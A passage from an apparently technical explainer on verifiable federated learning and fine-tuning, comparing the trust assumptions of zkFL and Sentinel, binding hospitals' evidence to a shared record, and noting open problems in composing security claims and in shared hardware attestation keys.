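The assumptions must also be compatible. zkFL is a poor match for Sentinel because it assumes honest clients, while Sentinel assumes an honest server. George and colleagues prove results about both clients and the server in one framework, but they treat a malicious client and a malicious server as separate cases and exclude collusion between them.

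The hospitals can avoid the simplest failures by requiring every piece of evidence to name the same run, round, member, dataset commitment and update, all taken from the shared record. Proving several claims at once is even safer. According to Rizzini and colleagues, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* uses a single proof for all four claims about a client, with almost no overhead beyond the proof of training.

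No general theorem yet states when the seven claims together amount to one guarantee. Rizzini and colleagues say their framework can't answer this question. They suggest defining a separate security test for each claim and then proving which combinations are safe. For attested hardware, the security model would also have to include the manufacturer's keys, which many unrelated systems share, so one leaked key could undermine several of them.
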